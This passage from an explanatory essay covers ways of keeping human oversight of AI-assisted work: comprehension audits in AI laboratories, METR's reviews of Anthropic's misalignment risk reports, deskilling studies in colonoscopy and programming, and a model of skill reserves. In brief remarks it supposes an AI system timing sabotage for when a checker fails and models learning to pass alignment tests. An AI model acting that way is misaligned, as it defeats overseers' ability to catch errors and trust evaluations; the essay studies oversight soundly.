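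### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for the work as well as the work itself. In a comprehension audit, contributors have to explain what they have built to an independent auditor, unaided, and stop if they can't. The steps are:

1. Auditors follow the laboratory's work and choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains a model. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output.
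2. They study the code, results and records without telling the contributors.
3. They call a meeting at notice too short for the contributors to make up for what they don't know.
4. The contributors answer questions for up to about ninety minutes. They can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the contributors can appeal.

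After a failure, the contributors would have to pause development, and the laboratory couldn't release anything that depends on the work until the contributors had fixed the gap in their understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems. Individuals would face no punishment, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

At least one person in the group has to be able to answer questions about each important part of the design, code and process. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field does not understand that well enough. If the expert on an important system left, the people who build on that expert's work would have about two months to learn the system before they had to stop changing it.

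Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which they had Claude draft and then edited. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Every change to the program has been reviewed. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the program could select an unfinished run based on tests that were never done. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

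In a second fictional case, a team passes although part of its analysis is wrong. One benchmark gave an odd result, and an engineer reran it and used the second result without a good reason for discarding the first. The engineer understands the problem when the auditor raises it, so the mistake counts as poor judgement rather than a lack of comprehension. This kind of audit therefore tests whether the laboratory can still find and fix its own mistakes, not whether its results are correct.

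A small number of random audits can expose a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching one at the 25 per cent failure rate.

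No laboratory has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would take two auditors about three months and roughly 1,000 combined hours, plus 150 hours of the laboratory's time. At about 45 hours per contribution, auditors could cover only a small sample. The audits might have a wider effect if staff knew that one could come at any time. A 1996 experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

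The proposal has weaknesses. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access have a reason to be lenient, and a laboratory that falls behind its competitors has a reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues want regulators to eventually require the audits and stop laboratories from choosing their own auditors. The auditors would also need as much expertise as the people they question, and few people outside the laboratories have it.

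### What an outside checker can see

Outside reviewers have begun to examine what laboratories say about the risks from their models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

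The reviewers had little access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Reviewers who work only from a report can find weak arguments in it but are unlikely to find evidence it omits.

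METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR had only limited access, but examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

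Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data for two further assessments, published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

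Greater access also brought more secrecy. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

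Outside review can still change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and expected the public report to reflect them.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on an alignment test may mean only that training has taught the model to pass it. A comparer at the *Nautical Almanac* could settle a disputed figure by recalculating it, but METR has no agreed calculation to repeat. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can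 work out better standards. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was that the information could help other companies develop AI faster.

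## Whether the skill to check survives automation: colonoscopy, programming and a model of reserves

Code review, comprehension audits and outside assessments need people who can recognise a mistake without the AI's help. People mostly learn to do that by doing the work themselves, and AI now does much of that work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies that automated a process still relied on a human operator to take over in rare, abnormal cases, but automation removed most of the routine work that had kept the operator in practice.

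Later research supports the general point that skills fade without use. Gan and Gan cite research finding that mental skills and skills that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, retain their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Checking a program is almost entirely a mental skill, so it may be especially easy to lose.

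### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using an AI system in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4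 per cent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational and compared one period with another. It had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so something else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate.

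Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

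Most of the fall came from the two centres that had started with the highest rates, one of which dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent. A centre that has had an unusually good three months often does worse in the next three, with or without AI.

Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, lower than their rate before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is puzzling because randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at searching and the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, the trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their control groups may also have got used to it. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

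Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general time trend because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months of part-time AI use are unlikely to have undone decades of practice. The doctors may have been searching less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance. A habit of searching less carefully could be much quicker to reverse than a real loss of skill.

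In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. They thought this shift would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

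Two other studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units for three years. Detection rates without AI did not fall, and the doctors who started with high rates kept improving. But over three years doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

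Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any such growth) of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
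|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the increase almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

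The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors had not benefited from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

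The studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. Even if skills do recover in the long run, a hospital whose AI fails one morning is in much the same position as the Polish centres on their days without it.

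### Programmers learning a new library

Those studies mostly concern people who already had the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI gets in the way of acquiring one. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI chat assistant that could write the complete answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

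The quiz had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference in scores was statistically significant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily have been chance.

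The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to diagnose them. This matters for code review, because a reviewer who can follow a program but can't find its errors can't do much to verify it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

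| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
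| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people in the last three groups scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and stronger or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86 per cent comes from two people.

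Random assignment makes the overall result more convincing than the before-and-after comparison in Poland, but the experiment lasted about an hour for each person. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure what anyone would remember months later, or whether experienced programmers lose existing skills. The assistant was a chat window using GPT-4o, an older model. Anthropic expects coding agents, which can do a whole task on their own, to affect learning more. It sells such agents, so it had no commercial reason to publicise this result.

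### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of Bainbridge's problem. An organisation has to detect a particular kind of error, using an automated checker that sometimes fails and people who can also check for themselves. Both contribute evidence, and the chance of detecting an error depends on the total:

detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645).

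Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. The 0.25 is the evidence that people contribute without special training, and the 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5 per cent of sound work. In the illustration, the weakest checker contributes 2.25 and the strongest 16, while a checker that has failed contributes nothing.

Suppose training raises the staff's skill from 1 to 2. The formula gives these detection rates:

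| | Skill of 1 | Skill of 2 | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest checker working | 99.4% | 99.6% | 2 |
| Weakest checker working | 59% | 68% | 94 |
| No checker | 30% | 44% | 143 |

The same training is therefore worth far less to an organisation with the strongest checker, as long as that checker works. Training still costs money, and so does practice, because people have to do work that AI could do faster. Skill also fades by 15 per cent in each period if nothing replaces it. An organisation that buys a better checker has less reason to pay for training or practice.

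Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep if it wanted to minimise the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors. It knows that the checker will be out of action 20 per cent of the time, and it bears the full cost of every error. After a long spell with the checker working, the results are:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
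|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation misses fewer than 1 error in 100 until the checker fails, and then misses almost 4 in 5. People with no special training would have missed only slightly more. The organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately and has nearly caught up after ten periods.

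In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. During failures, though, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent, a problem that a manager who looked only at the long-run average would not see.

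A regulator could instead require the organisation to be able to detect at least half of all errors at any time. This would add about 15 per cent to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing to the costs of the other two, which already keep enough skill. Another option is to accept more false alarms while the checker is down. If staff may flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, the 21.5 per cent detection rate rises to 50.6 per cent with no extra training. This is more useful when suspicious work can wait than when somebody has to decide at once.

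### Why the reserve has to be 1.372

An organisation can promise to retrain its staff if the checker fails, but the training won't help until it takes effect. Suppose the staff need a skill of at least 1 whenever the checker is down, and lose 10 per cent of their skill each period. Training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Until then, the organisation has to manage with what it has:

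| Skill at the start | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Starting with a skill of exactly 1 is enough only for the first period. Three losses of 10 per cent leave 0.9³, or 0.729, of the starting skill, so to have 1 left the staff need to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372.

The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to help, the organisation would have seven losses to cover and would need a reserve of 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09. It could manage with less if some people were already in training, if the failure ended sooner, or if checking by hand kept the staff in practice.

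These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real organisation. The model treats people and the checker as separate sources of evidence, so it overstates their combined value if they tend to miss the same errors. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people use the checker well instead of deferring to it, and that everyone knows when it has failed. An unnoticed failure would be worse, because nobody would start retraining.

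The model's main result also depends on extra evidence having diminishing returns, which it does at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the false-alarm limit is below about 2.3 per cent and detection is poor, a better checker can make human skill more valuable instead.

Finally, errors in the model are equally common whether or not the checker works. That assumption would be unsafe for an AI system trying to get sabotage past its reviewers, because the system could wait for the checker to fail. An average miss rate of 8.8 per cent would then give little reassurance. A minimum standard that applies at all times would give more protection, though only against the kinds of error it covers.

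Nobody has yet tested whether better checking tools cause organisations to keep less skill, as the model predicts. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and repeatedly testing people, without the tool, on planted errors. These tests would need many cases, because even with 100 errors and 100 sound examples, the uncertainty in the skill score is about twice the loss from one period without practice in the illustration.

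### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year. Quiet shifts do little to prepare them for an accident, so it matters that they also practise specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary.

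American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, but this rule doesn't measure how much they fly by hand in between. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at it. The FAA also had little ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it had little way of knowing whether its advice was working.

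Recent practice seems to matter. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This is only a correlation, but it's a reason to doubt that a long career can substitute for staying in practice.

Hospitals could do something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and recording performance with and without it separately. But doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss polyps they would have found with it. In Norway, less experienced doctors found a polyp of the measured size in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than they had before using it. Simulation avoids that risk, but it is useful practice only if the simulated cases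 are enough like real ones.

An organisation would also have to make sure that people really were practising without AI. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter instructions, about a quarter of that group still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to reliably compare people working with and without AI.

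For software, Gan and Gan suggest requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, testing people regularly on planted errors, and supervising those who fall below the minimum until they are back in practice. Comprehension audits test whether staff can explain their own work, so they would complement the planted-error tests. Neither method would help much with a kind of error that nobody had thought to plant or ask about.

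### Where the next checkers will come from

Practice rules help people keep skills they already have, but those people eventually retire, and their replacements have to learn the skills somewhere. Gan argues that junior staff learn to judge work partly by producing it, making mistakes and learning what a correct result requires. If AI takes over the junior work, it may also remove the training for senior work. Some of the army's human computers made a similar move from calculation to programming in the 1940s, but they had already learned to calculate by hand.

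There is some evidence that companies are hiring fewer juniors. Gan cites payroll data showing that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Another study, using records for about 65 million American workers, found that junior employment at companies recruiting people to introduce generative AI fell by about 9 per cent relative to other companies within six quarters. The fall was mainly due to reduced hiring, and senior employment showed no such change.

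AI may not be the main cause, though. Jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home. When researchers included both factors in the same analysis of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the remote work effect remained. Gan found no fall in entry-age employment in his own test, although his data didn't measure hiring directly.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes has also fallen, dropping by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 per cent. Press coverage has linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

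The fall in enrolment is weak evidence about future checkers. The figures don't show why fewer people enrolled, and the field had been growing unusually fast until recently. The students who stayed away may have been those least likely to become expert reviewers. Graduate programmes also recruit heavily abroad, so visa rules could explain part of their larger fall. A degree is only one way into the work, and many code reviewers learned most of what they know on the job, so a fall in junior hiring may matter more than a fall in enrolment.

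If the supply of experts is shrinking, the effect will take a long time to show. Suppose new staff need ten years to become senior, about 3.3 per cent of senior staff leave each year, and the intake of juniors suddenly halves. In Gan's model, the number of senior staff would not change for the first ten years. It would be about 14 per cent lower after twenty years and would eventually halve. Gan calls this prediction untested, and generative AI has not been in wide use for long enough to test it.
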